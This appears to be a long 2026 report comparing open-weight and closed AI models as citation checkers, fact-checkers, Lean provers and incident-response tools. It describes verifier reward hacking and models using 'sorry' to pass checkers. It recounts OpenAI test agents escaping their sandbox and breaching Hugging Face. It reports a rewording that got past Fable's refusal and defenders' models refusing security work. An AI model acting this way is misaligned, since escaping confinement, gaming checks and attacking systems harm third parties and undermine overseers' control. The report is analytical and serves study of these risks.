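The most striking result against open verifiers comes from the narrower task of detecting invented references, which language models sometimes produce and scientific conferences have begun to screen for. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether models could tell genuine bibliography entries from false ones. In the main comparison, the models had to answer from memory. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of the false entries and wrongly flagged 15.4% of the real ones. Open Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights flagged more than 95% of all entries, true or false.

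These Qwen models would look excellent if judged by recall, and F1 would not reveal their weakness either. Of the 1,119 entries, 606 were false, so a program that flagged every entry would have a precision of 54%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 70%. That is higher than the 63% F1 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which missed half of the false entries but flagged only 5% of the real ones.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) deals with this by using all four possible outcomes. Let TP be the number of false entries the model flags, FN the false entries it misses, FP the real entries it flags, and TN the real entries it leaves alone. Then

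MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect verifier scores 1, and one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth scores 0. Suppose a model flags 95% of entries whether they are false or not. There are 606 false entries and 513 real ones, so

TP × TN = (0.95 × 606) × (0.05 × 513)

FP × FN = (0.95 × 513) × (0.05 × 606).

The two products are equal, so the coefficient is 0. If the model flags everything, TN and FN are both zero and the formula gives 0/0, which is conventionally also counted as 0. Opus 4.7 scores 0.755. DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open model, catches 91.1% of false entries, slightly more than Opus, but it also flags 70.2% of the real ones, so its coefficient is only 0.268.

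The open and closed models also differ in size and in the age of their training data, so the gap can't be attributed to openness alone. Qwen3-32B is a small model, and Opus 4.7 is presumably much larger. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small closed model, also did much worse than the larger Claude models. Training data matters because most of the models treated papers they had never seen as fabricated. On papers from 2024 and 2025, the false-alarm rate of the closed GPT-5.1 rose from 41% to 76%. All the open models in the main comparison have older training data than Opus 4.7. When Kim and colleagues tried DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model with more recent data, it came close to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Small open models are therefore useless for this job without modification, but the best open ones may be good enough.

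Even Opus 4.7 wrongly flags too many real citations for anyone to act on its verdicts directly. If 2% of citations are false, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference, only about 11% of its flags are correct. That is roughly eight real citations flagged for every false one it catches. On the same test, the share of real entries it flagged rose from 7.2% in May 2026 to 15.4% in September, which Kim and colleagues attribute to changes in the hosted service.

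Looking citations up first worked much better. Kim and colleagues wrote a program that checks each entry against bibliographic databases and passes only the uncertain cases to a language model, which can also run searches. With Sonnet 4.6, the combination caught 99% of the false entries and flagged 3.7% of the real ones. With GPT-5.1, which flagged 41% of the real entries on its own, the combination caught 97.4% of the false entries and flagged 3.9% of the real ones. These are best-case figures because the researchers developed the program alongside the test, and they did not try an open model in the second stage. Still, since the program made GPT-5.1 so much more accurate, it could plausibly do the same for a mediocre open model.

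Database access alone did not have this effect. GPT-5.1 with up to five lookups per entry caught more false entries but flagged 48% of the real ones, because it tended to treat a paper's absence from one database as proof that the paper did not exist.

Written rules can also make up for a small model's weaknesses. In *VerifiedLab*, Yao, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked ten open-weight verifiers whether values an AI had extracted from solar-cell papers matched an expert's reading. Without rules, the verifiers often rejected correct values because the wording or notation differed, for instance when one version abbreviated a journal's name. The researchers then supplied expert rules on what counts as the same value. In three of four model families, the smallest model with the rules beat the largest without them. The rules did not help verifiers that accepted wrong values too readily. The reference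 verdicts came from a single proprietary model, so part of the improvement may be closer agreement with that model's tendencies.

### Fact-checking depends on the search

Early open verifiers checked claims against evidence they were given and did not search for it themselves. One of them, MiniCheck, is a model with 7 billion weights that decides whether a document supports a statement. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 test examples from 14 datasets and found that 117 had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous. MiniCheck had seemed to outperform much larger models, but on the corrected set, called ClearFacts, it dropped from second to fifth of nine models, with an F1 of 81.2% (averaged over the two possible verdicts). The closed Claude 3.7 Sonnet led with 86.0%, and an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights came third with 82.9%. MiniCheck was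 weakest on statements that required several steps of reasoning.

In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained the open Qwen3-8B to check claims by choosing at each step whether to run a search, open a page or give a verdict. The closed GPT-5.1 corrected Qwen3-8B's training examples step by step. Across six datasets, OpenFC judged 70.4% of claims correctly, compared with 65.0% for GPT-5.4 using OpenAI's own web search.

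| Average accuracy | Three datasets used in OpenFC's training | Three other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFC | 84.1% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.4 with web search | 73.8% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-8B with OpenFC's search tools | 58.8% | 42.4% |

Nearly all of the lead comes from the datasets OpenFC trained on, where it could learn how the annotators use labels such as "conflicting evidence". On unfamiliar datasets, the two systems perform equally well. That is still a good result for a model with 8 billion parameters, and fourteen points better than the same model without the training. Wang and colleagues have promised to release the trained model.

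Web search doesn't always make a model better at checking claims. On health claims, GPT-5.4 was right 61% of the time without tools and 56% of the time with web search. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger effect from giving Claude Opus 4.8 the same prompt and the same 63 real-world claims with different evidence. The model judged 87.3% of the claims correctly with evidence that human annotators had chosen, 81.0% with no evidence, and 38.1% with passages from a simple keyword search.

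The exact size of that effect is uncertain. The sample is small, and on 55 claims about the climate the gap was only 11 points. The 63 claims come from published fact-checks, so Opus may have memorized some of the answers, which would explain how it did so well with no evidence. Keyword search improved the older open Llama 3.1 70B on the same dataset, from 64% to 71%. Perhaps Opus gave more weight to the irrelevant passages and concluded that the claims lacked support. It is much more certain that good evidence matters. Across four datasets, the two Llama models gained 14 to 22 points when given the annotators' evidence instead of search results, which is more than most of the gaps between open and closed models in this section.

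Users of open models are at a practical disadvantage. A company such as OpenAI sells its model with web search built in, while someone who runs a downloaded model has to build or rent a search tool.

A fact-checking system can fail even when it has the evidence it needs. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) ran an open model with 9 billion weights on 293 claims. They first made the search easy by using small collections built around the annotators' evidence, and a single search found everything needed for 226 of the 228 claims that had evidence. Yet the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence clearly supported or refuted. The model had the full evidence for 33 of these. It did not reach a verdict on 15 of them, and on the other 18 it did, but the system's automatic consistency rules overturned it.

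One of the claims was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions. The model correctly reasoned that the claim was false but wrote "supported" in the verdict field. The rules changed this to "not enough information" because they found no passage to support it. Ten judges from eight model families, working from fixed sets of evidence, also abstained and had verdicts overturned, so the problem isn't limited to one small open model.

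When the same system had to search full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Letting the model plan and repeat its searches did not recover the loss.

### When the verdict becomes a training target

A model in training has many chances to find its verifier's mistakes. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average, even if they scored well because the verifier was wrong. In mathematics, a proof checker can rule out most such mistakes, but for most other work developers have only judges and approximate rules.

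Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a task whose true score a program can compute. A model with 4 billion weights had to name the features of a request, such as the user's role or the tool involved, that explained why an access-control policy allowed or blocked it. The true score is high when the explanation names those features and no others. One flawed verifier checked only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision, so an explanation that named every feature always passed.

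The model learned to pad its explanations. By the end of training, the flawed verifier scored it at 0.940 out of 1, while its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In one late example, it named eight features when three determined the outcome. Training on the true score instead raised that score to about 0.87.

Other kinds of error did less harm. Random mistakes mostly slowed learning. A verifier that checked only whether the model had stated the decision correctly soon gave every attempt full marks. Because no attempt then scored above average, the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 steps. A language-model judge did no damage, but it only had to identify which features an explanation named, and a program calculated the score.

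The model exploited errors in its favour, and the judges that Sun and colleagues tested mostly err in that direction. The most lenient were open models without special training. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 54% of the failed attempts, compared with 11% for Claude Opus 4.8. OS-Shepherd-9B accepted 14%, partly because the researchers had given it extra training on failed attempts that looked like successes. A developer who saves money by using an open judge without special training may therefore reward an agent for claiming success. That risk is only slightly higher with OS-Shepherd-9B than with Opus.

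Developers can check for this problem before training. Arunkumar and colleagues gave each verifier pairs of explanations whose true scores they knew, and counted how often it preferred the worse one. The verifier that rewarded padding did so in 21% of pairs. They also recorded whether each verifier's scores were too high or too low on average. From these figures and a short trial run, they could predict what kind of damage training would do, but not how much. In ten repeat runs with different models and settings, the padding verifier always did harm, but the amount varied widely. The tests used small models and one type of task, so it is unclear how well the method would work for judging long agent records.

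The check needs only the verifier's scores, so it works for both open and closed verifiers. If the verifier is lenient, someone with its weights can retrain it, as Sun and colleagues did with Qwen3.5-9B. The user of a proprietary API model may only be able to change the prompt.

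## If a proof checker gives the verdict, does it matter whose model wrote the proof?

A proof that passes the checker is equally trustworthy whether an open or a closed model wrote it. The choice of model still affects which proofs people can get and what they cost. Open provers are much cheaper per attempt, but closed models have produced the longest and hardest proofs.

### From a specification to a verdict

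Formal verification means proving that code does what a specification requires, in enough detail for a program to check every step. A proof covers every input, including those that no one thought to test. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses linear search as an example. The function receives a list *a* of *n* numbers in ascending order and a target *t*. It should return the position *r* of the first number that is at least *t*, or *n* if none is.

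The first step is to write the specification. It has a precondition, which the input must meet, and a postcondition, which the output must then meet:

- precondition: *a*[*i*] ≤ *a*[*j*] whenever *i* < *j*
- postcondition: *r* ≤ *n*, every number before position *r* is less than *t*, and every number from position *r* onwards is at least *t*.

For the list [2, 5, 5, 9] and the target 5, only *r* = 1 meets the postcondition, since positions count from 0.

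The second step is the code. The function starts at position 0 and moves forward one position at a time until it finds a number that is at least *t*. If it reaches the end of the list first, it returns *n*.

Next, a model proposes a proof. Its central claim is that whenever the function reaches position *i*, every earlier number is less than *t*. This holds at the start, when there are no earlier numbers, and each time the function moves on, because it only passes numbers less than *t*. If the function stops at a number at least *t*, all later numbers are also at least *t*, because the list is in ascending order. The function must also finish, since *n* − *i* shrinks with every move.

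The model writes this argument as a series of commands in a language such as Lean. Lean builds a complete proof from the commands, and its kernel accepts or rejects that proof. If the precondition that the list is in ascending order were missing, the function could be given the list [2, 9, 3] and the target 5. It would stop at the 9 and return 1, although the 3 comes later and is less than 5. The step that relied on ascending order would be unjustified, and Lean would reject the proof, however convincing the model's explanation sounded. The model can then read the error message and try again.

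### Why an unreliable model can be good enough

A language-model judge sometimes accepts bad work, which limits how many attempts a model can safely be given. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. In 50 attempts, it has a 92% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A proof checker accepts only the correct ones. About 47 or 48 of the 50 proofs would be bad, so a judge that wrongly accepted 5% of bad proofs would pass about as many bad ones as good ones.

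The checker therefore has to be trustworthy, and it helps if it is small and open to inspection. Zhao and colleagues contrast Lean's small kernel with Dafny, a verification language that hands much of the proving to a large automatic solver with a history of bugs. Lean is free, open-source software. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove code correct, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. Few programs ever had such proofs because writing them by hand took so much work, but AI can now write them.

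### What open provers can do

In March 2026, Mistral released Leanstral, an open-weight model trained to work in Lean. Mistral AI's *Leanstral* (2026) compares it with Claude models on contributions to a real project to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The models had to complete proofs and define new mathematical concepts.

| Model | Attempts | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leanstral | 1 | $18 | 21.9 |
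| Leanstral | 2 | $36 | 26.3 |
| Leanstral | 4 | $72 | 29.3 |
| Leanstral | 8 | $145 | 31.0 |
| Leanstral | 16 | $290 | 31.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | $184 | 23.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | $549 | 23.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | $1,650 | 39.6 |

With two attempts, Leanstral beat Sonnet at about a fifteenth of the cost. It also beat much larger general-purpose open models, including Kimi K2.5, whose score peaked at about 20. But each doubling of Leanstral's attempts added less: 4.4 points, then 3.0, 1.7 and 0.9. Leanstral would probably never have caught up with Opus through more attempts, because it could not write some of the proofs. Mistral designed the test and ran all the models in its own coding tool, which may have suited Leanstral better than Claude. The proof checker can't confirm that a new definition captures the intended concept, so someone still has to read the definitions.

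Mistral has since released Leanstral 1.5. It solves 587 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a university mathematics competition, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks and catches real bugs*. Among the systems in Mistral's comparison, only the closed Aleph Prover solves more. Mistral also ran the model on 57 open-source code repositories and found five previously unknown bugs. This result is more relevant to safety than competition problems, but it's hard to judge without knowing how many bugs the model missed. The model has 119 billion weights, and the launch command in Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B* spreads them over four graphics cards, so running it locally requires more than an ordinary PC.

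Goedel-Code-Prover, a much smaller open model with 8 billion weights, did well on code by splitting proofs into parts. It proposes intermediate claims, or lemmas, before it tries to prove anything. Lean confirms that the lemmas together imply the goal, and a testing tool tries random inputs to rule out false lemmas. The system prefers lemmas that are simpler than the goal, as measured by the number of operators. In one example, a goal with 18 operators splits into lemmas with 7 and 8. The model then tries to prove each lemma and uses Lean's error messages to correct its attempts.

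In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that their prover of the same name solved 62.0% of 427 tasks that supplied both the code and the specification. The strongest rival, another open prover, solved 23.8%, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored below 24% on each of the three benchmarks in the set. However, the comparison did not equalise computing effort. The rivals had 128 attempts at each task, and most wrote each proof in one go, while Goedel-Code-Prover searched and corrected itself over many rounds, in up to 32 parallel runs. On Verina, one of the benchmarks, it solved 29.1% of tasks with a single run and 68.8% with 32 runs.

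The method accounts for much of the lead. Gemini-3-Flash proved 19.6% of the Verina tasks alone, but 54.4% when GPT-5.2-Pro split the goals into lemmas for it. The small open model still scored 14 points higher than that pair, although Li and colleagues had trained it on proofs by GPT-5.2 and Gemini.

Writing the code as well as the proof is harder. When Zhao and colleagues asked models for both in Lean, GPT-5.3 Codex completed 9 of 77 algorithms in one run. The open gpt-oss-120b completed about 5 in one run and 11 over ten runs. Lean's error messages helped it little after the first few rounds of correction, so starting again works better than continuing to repair a failed proof. In Dafny, the closed models had a clearer lead. The best two completed 40% to 43% in one run, while gpt-oss-120b completed 29% over ten runs.

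Real software projects also define many of their own concepts, which a prover trained on standard mathematics has never seen. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 proof tasks from 23 such projects. With the relevant definitions supplied, Gemini-3-Pro solved 41.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 31.2% and GPT-5.2 12.6%. The open Goedel-Prover-V2, an older model trained for mathematics, solved 5.6%, though unlike the closed models it had no outside loop to feed error messages back to it. Competition scores are probably a poor basis for choosing a prover to verify a large codebase.

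The closed models in these tests are now several generations old. In August 2026, an internal Anthropic model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 finished the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the project from which Mistral had taken its test. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of the project, and they succeeded only on an open platform that kept a shared map of what remained to prove. The project did not compare the model with open provers, and good organisation might take an open model a long way too. But the task is far larger than any in the reported results for Leanstral or Goedel-Code-Prover, so closed models probably have a large lead on very long proofs.

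### A closed model's result that anyone can check

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* on/off switches and a list of rules. Each rule gives a setting for each of three switches, and at least one of the three must match. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant *c* > 0 such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps.

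Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, it is

2^(*O*(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*))),

where *O* hides a constant. As *n* grows, log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any *c* one might choose.

OpenAI published a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. A student with no access to OpenAI's model can download the proof and run the checker. Without Lean, other researchers would have had to work through the argument by hand. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, found the first version completely unreadable, according to the China Science Daily report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026). Impagliazzo and colleagues prepared a clearer version before the release,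 and two other researchers soon posted simpler proofs.

A person still had to confirm that the Lean theorem matches OpenAI's claim. Szeider did this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found the statement correct. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store, so the theorem is true but will not speed up any real program.

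### What the user still has to trust

The kernel can have bugs too. Lean files can contain programs that run during checking, and in July 2026 researchers found two bugs that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, even a false one. One researcher found the first with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes (2026). The second also got past comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs, according to the notes for the next release (2026).

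A second checker written by different people helps, because a false proof then has to exploit a bug in each, which is difficult but possible. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the false proof in the second case also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker, because of a separate bug. The developers pushed a fix to the kernel within an hour of the report. Anthropic ran its Fermat proof through both comparator and nanoda. *Lean4Lean* (2026) adds another checker, written in Lean itself, that can verify Lean's entire main mathematics library at speeds 20% to 50% below the original's.

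The display can also mislead. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof with Lean's blue checkmarks beside it. The fault was in a function that cuts up text, and the kernel was sound.

More often, a proof assumes what it should prove. Lean's "sorry" command marks a gap for someone to fill later, and some models in Zhao and colleagues' tests used it to get past the checker. Other shortcuts let Lean accept a claim because a compiled program returned "true", so the user must also trust the compiler, which is much larger than the kernel. Li and colleagues rejected all such proofs and allowed only Lean's three standard axioms. Anyone can apply the same rule, and it should cover open and closed models alike, since training that rewards passing the checker can encourage either kind to use these shortcuts.

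### When the specification is wrong or missing

A correct proof is worthless if the specification is wrong. For example, if a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Zhao and colleagues cite a finding by the company Harmonic that 10% of the specifications in Verina had errors, although Verina's developers had tested them. Li and colleagues' random testing found counterexamples in 47 of their 427 tasks, or about one in nine, showing that the code did not meet the specification.

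A specification can also be correct but incomplete. The linear search specification doesn't cover speed, and a much faster binary search would meet it too. In Zhao and colleagues' Lean tests, half of the GPT-5.3 Codex solutions that passed the checker failed a later check for cheating or using a different algorithm from the one requested.

One example is lean-zip, a compression library that a Lean developer built in about two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (chihchengliang, 2026) describes its main theorem, which guarantees that compressing and then decompressing any input under one gibibyte returns the original. That theorem alone would also hold for a program that compressed nothing. Automated testing with 105 million runs then found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. kirancodes (2026) traces one to Lean's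 runtime, the software every compiled Lean program relies on, where a crafted 156-byte ZIP file could cause a memory overflow. The other was in the archive reader, which used the size stated in the file without checking it.

Amazon already uses a formally verified library to add the random noise that keeps individuals' records private in one of its data-sharing services, according to Lean's developers (2026). Formal verification suits this job because the privacy that the noise should provide has an exact mathematical definition.

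Most safety questions have no formal definition that a proof checker could use. Nobody can write a formula for harassment, or for whether a research summary is misleading. A developer could prove that a forum's software hides every post its guard model flags, but not that the model flags the right posts.

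## What do downloaded weights allow that an API does not?

Someone who runs a model from its weights can decide which requests it handles, keep using the same version indefinitely, and study its internal computations. Companies that sell access through an API have begun to lift their filters for vetted security staff, and some return output probabilities. But their customers can't study the model's internal computations, and the company can end the service.

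### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a real vulnerability into a working attack, as Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work. The models could reach the outside world only through Artifactory, a program that fetched software packages for them. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents running mostly on an unreleased research model found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions to their tasks and tried to steal them.

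On 10 July, an agent found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. The next day, an agent published a dataset that pointed to files on whatever machine opened it. Hugging Face's server processed this dataset and returned its own settings, including credentials for internal systems. Another malicious dataset hid a command in a template (a text with blanks for software to fill in), and the server ran the command. By 13 July, the agents had run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and had copied four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, in which the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to the tests.

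Hugging Face noticed the break-in because a language model was sorting its security alerts. Its staff then had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that they first sent the log to proprietary models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

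The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys, which took hours instead of the usual days. The agents had split up and encrypted many of their commands, and the team deciphered most of them. Because the model ran in house, the team could analyze the log without putting the credentials in it on another company's servers while Hugging Face was still dealing with the first leak.

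The evidence that GLM-5.2 did this well comes from Hugging Face itself, though OpenAI's account of the attack agrees on the main steps. There is no comparison with an unfiltered closed model. The job apparently didn't need the best model available. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, rated GLM-5.2's overall capabilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released seven months before the attack. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) describes independent tests in which GLM-5.2 was competitive at specific investigation tasks. These tests did not show that it could match Anthropic's restricted Mythos models at building attacks, but investigators rarely need to build them.

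Other defenders have had similar trouble. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a team's security requests, including one to scan a program called OpenWorker. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders face high refusal rates across the leading models.

Hugging Face added that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The same commands can come from an attacker writing them or a victim trying to understand them, so the text alone isn't enough to decide who should get help. Willison is more critical and thinks the restrictions may be making people less safe, since attackers can avoid them. Hugging Face advised choosing a capable model that can run on one's own machines, and testing it, before an attack happens.

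### Would vetted access have been enough?

A provider can also solve the problem by checking who the customer is. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) had announced a pilot in February, before the attack, and Anthropic had its own programme. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Claude's filters blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved three hours later. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, argued after the attack that no leading provider offered a verified route for people responding to attacks, which was too strong given these programmes.

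Anthropic's programme would still have been a poor fit for Hugging Face that week. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* gives the terms as of mid-July, when the company aimed to answer applications within two business days. If Hugging Face had applied on Monday 13 July, when the attack ended, it could have expected an answer by Wednesday, the day before it published its findings. Applying in June would have avoided this delay, but two other problems would have remained. The programme did not cover Fable, one of the two models that had refused, and members had to let Anthropic retain their data, which would have included the stolen credentials.

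OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it had brought Hugging Face into its programme after the attack. Both companies then expanded what they offered.

| Level of access | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
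| Anthropic, Specialized | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, code review | Organisations and individuals | – |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Vulnerability research and exploit testing, with specially trained models | Organisations and individuals | – |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the current rules, which in October replaced a single level of access with three and added the Mythos models. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its registration details and confirm that its staff use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access won't allow long-lived keys. OpenAI has required individual members to use hardware security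 keys since September. By then it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), and had promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for groups such as water utilities and community banks.

A vetted API customer can get a model without its usual filters, but the model may still refuse requests because it was trained to. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of requests for advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual filters and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. The test requests were for building attacks, so the 2.0% does not mean that Blue would fail at defensive work such as reading a log,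 and OpenAI lists incident response among Blue's uses. But if the model refuses, a Blue customer has to apply for a higher level of access, while someone with the weights can try to train the refusals away.

A company that already has approval now has much less reason to fear a refusal during an attack, but some of Hugging Face's other reasons for using an open model still apply. Anthropic normally requires data retention, although organisations with an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can avoid it. It also plans to let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control. Anthropic warns that approved users may still have requests blocked. A firm that investigates break-ins for clients needs a separate approval, which takes about a week.

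An open model and vetted access both take preparation, and a security team can reasonably arrange both. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* reports that Michael Dalton of OpenAI told the Black Hat security conference in August that defenders should start experimenting with both frontier and open-weight models.

### The hardware for a model of this size

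The memory that a model's weights take up is simple to estimate:

gigabytes ≈ billions of weights × bits per weight / 8.

GLM-5.2 descends from GLM-5, which has 744 billion weights. If GLM-5.2 is about the same size, it needs roughly 1,490 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight, 744 at 8 bits and 372 at 4 bits, plus some for the text it is processing. Rounding the weights to fewer bits saves memory but can make the model less accurate. GLM-5 uses only about 40 billion weights for each token, which reduces the computation, but all the weights still have to be in memory.

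One reader commenting on Hugging Face's disclosure wondered whether a small company would need a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, which together have more than 2,000 gigabytes of memory, to run the model. Another replied that four "sparks" would do, presumably meaning Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop machine with 128 gigabytes. Four of them have 512 gigabytes, enough for the 4-bit version with about 140 to spare, and would cost roughly $16,000 at the 2025 launch price of about $4,000 each.

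The cheaper set-up would be slower. If each of the 17,000 events takes up 300 tokens, the log is about 5 million tokens long. A machine that processes 500 tokens a second would need nearly three hours for one pass, while a server that processes 10,000 a second would need under ten minutes. An investigation involves many passes over parts of the log. Three hours per pass is tolerable for investigating an attack after it has ended, but too slow while the attacker still has access.

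A company that can't justify buying hardware can rent a server from a cloud provider for a few days and install the model there. The log is then on the provider's machine, which matters little if the company already keeps its systems there. Using the model through another company's API costs even less, but that company receives the log and could apply its own filters.

Another option is a smaller model. One reader asked whether a Qwen model with 27 billion weights would be enough. At 4 bits per weight, it would fit on a good gaming graphics card. But it may not be capable enough, because small open models did much worse than large ones when Peng and colleagues had them judge long records of coding agents' work. A company could test the model on the log of an old incident that its staff have already explained. The company should also download the weights well in advance, because most people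 get open models from Hugging Face, which was itself under attack in July.

### When hosted access ends

SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Goniomma's *Banned for fixing bugs* (2026), a brief news summary, reports that the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order covering Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Export controls restrict foreign access, but Anthropic took both models offline worldwide, withdrawing Fable 5 within a week of its release.

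The order followed an unpublished Amazon paper on how to get around Fable's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who read the paper, says Fable refused to review some code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code". More than 100 security experts signed an open letter calling the order dangerous. They pointed out that other models, including the open-weight Kimi 2.7, gave the same results.

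Fable 5 was available again by mid-July, when Hugging Face tried it on the attack log, so the interruption lasted about five weeks at most. That is still a long time for a security team that relies on one model. Anyone who had downloaded Kimi could have kept working, because a government can't switch off every copy of a downloaded model, even if it forbids people to use it.

Access can also fail for mundane reasons. OpenAI has apologised for an error that disrupted some individuals' access to Daybreak. It asked them to verify their identity again and warned that this would not guarantee restored access. Individual members can lose approval if they remove their last qualifying security key, according to OpenAI's help pages. A defender might not discover such a problem until an attack begins.

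Google plans to shut down Perspective API, a free service that scores how toxic a comment is, on 31 December 2026. Many websites use it for moderation, and researchers have used its scores to measure toxicity. An open guard model can take over the moderation, but if a site hides comments that Perspective scores above 0.8, the same threshold on another model will hide different comments, and perhaps many more. The site can choose a matching threshold by scoring the same few thousand comments with both systems, but it has to do this before Perspective shuts down. Researchers face a worse problem because nobody will be able to score new text with Perspective to compare it with earlier results.

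### Repeating a test exactly

When an auditor reports that a model behaves badly, other people need to be able to check the finding. With downloaded weights, they can confirm that they have the same file and run the same test years later. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), who reviewed 373 studies for *EvalSafetyGap*, recommend tracking models over time with locked versions, which is difficult when the owner of a hosted model keeps changing it. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 did worse in September than in May, but outsiders can't go back to the service that Kim and colleagues tested in May to find out why.

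Fixing the weights isn't enough to get identical answers. Models usually choose each word partly at random, though the user can set the software to always take the most likely word. Even then, the calculated probabilities may differ slightly, because computers round the results of their sums and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. On a shared server, this order can change with the number of requests being handled at once. A tiny difference may change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and this changes the rest of the answer. Someone who runs the model alone can keep the hardware, the software and the number of simultaneous requests the same.

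### Probabilities that a provider may withhold

The probabilities that a model gives to its possible next words help a great deal when it has to judge which of two pieces of work is better. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, had a model score pairs of attempts at computer tasks on a 20-point scale. An ordinary judge reports only its chosen score, and in 27% of comparisons both attempts got the same one. Kwok and colleagues instead averaged over all the scores the model might have given:

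*R* = Σ *p*(*g*) × *g*, for *g* from 1 to 20,

where *p*(*g*) is the probability of score *g*. (The full method also averages over several criteria and repeated runs.)

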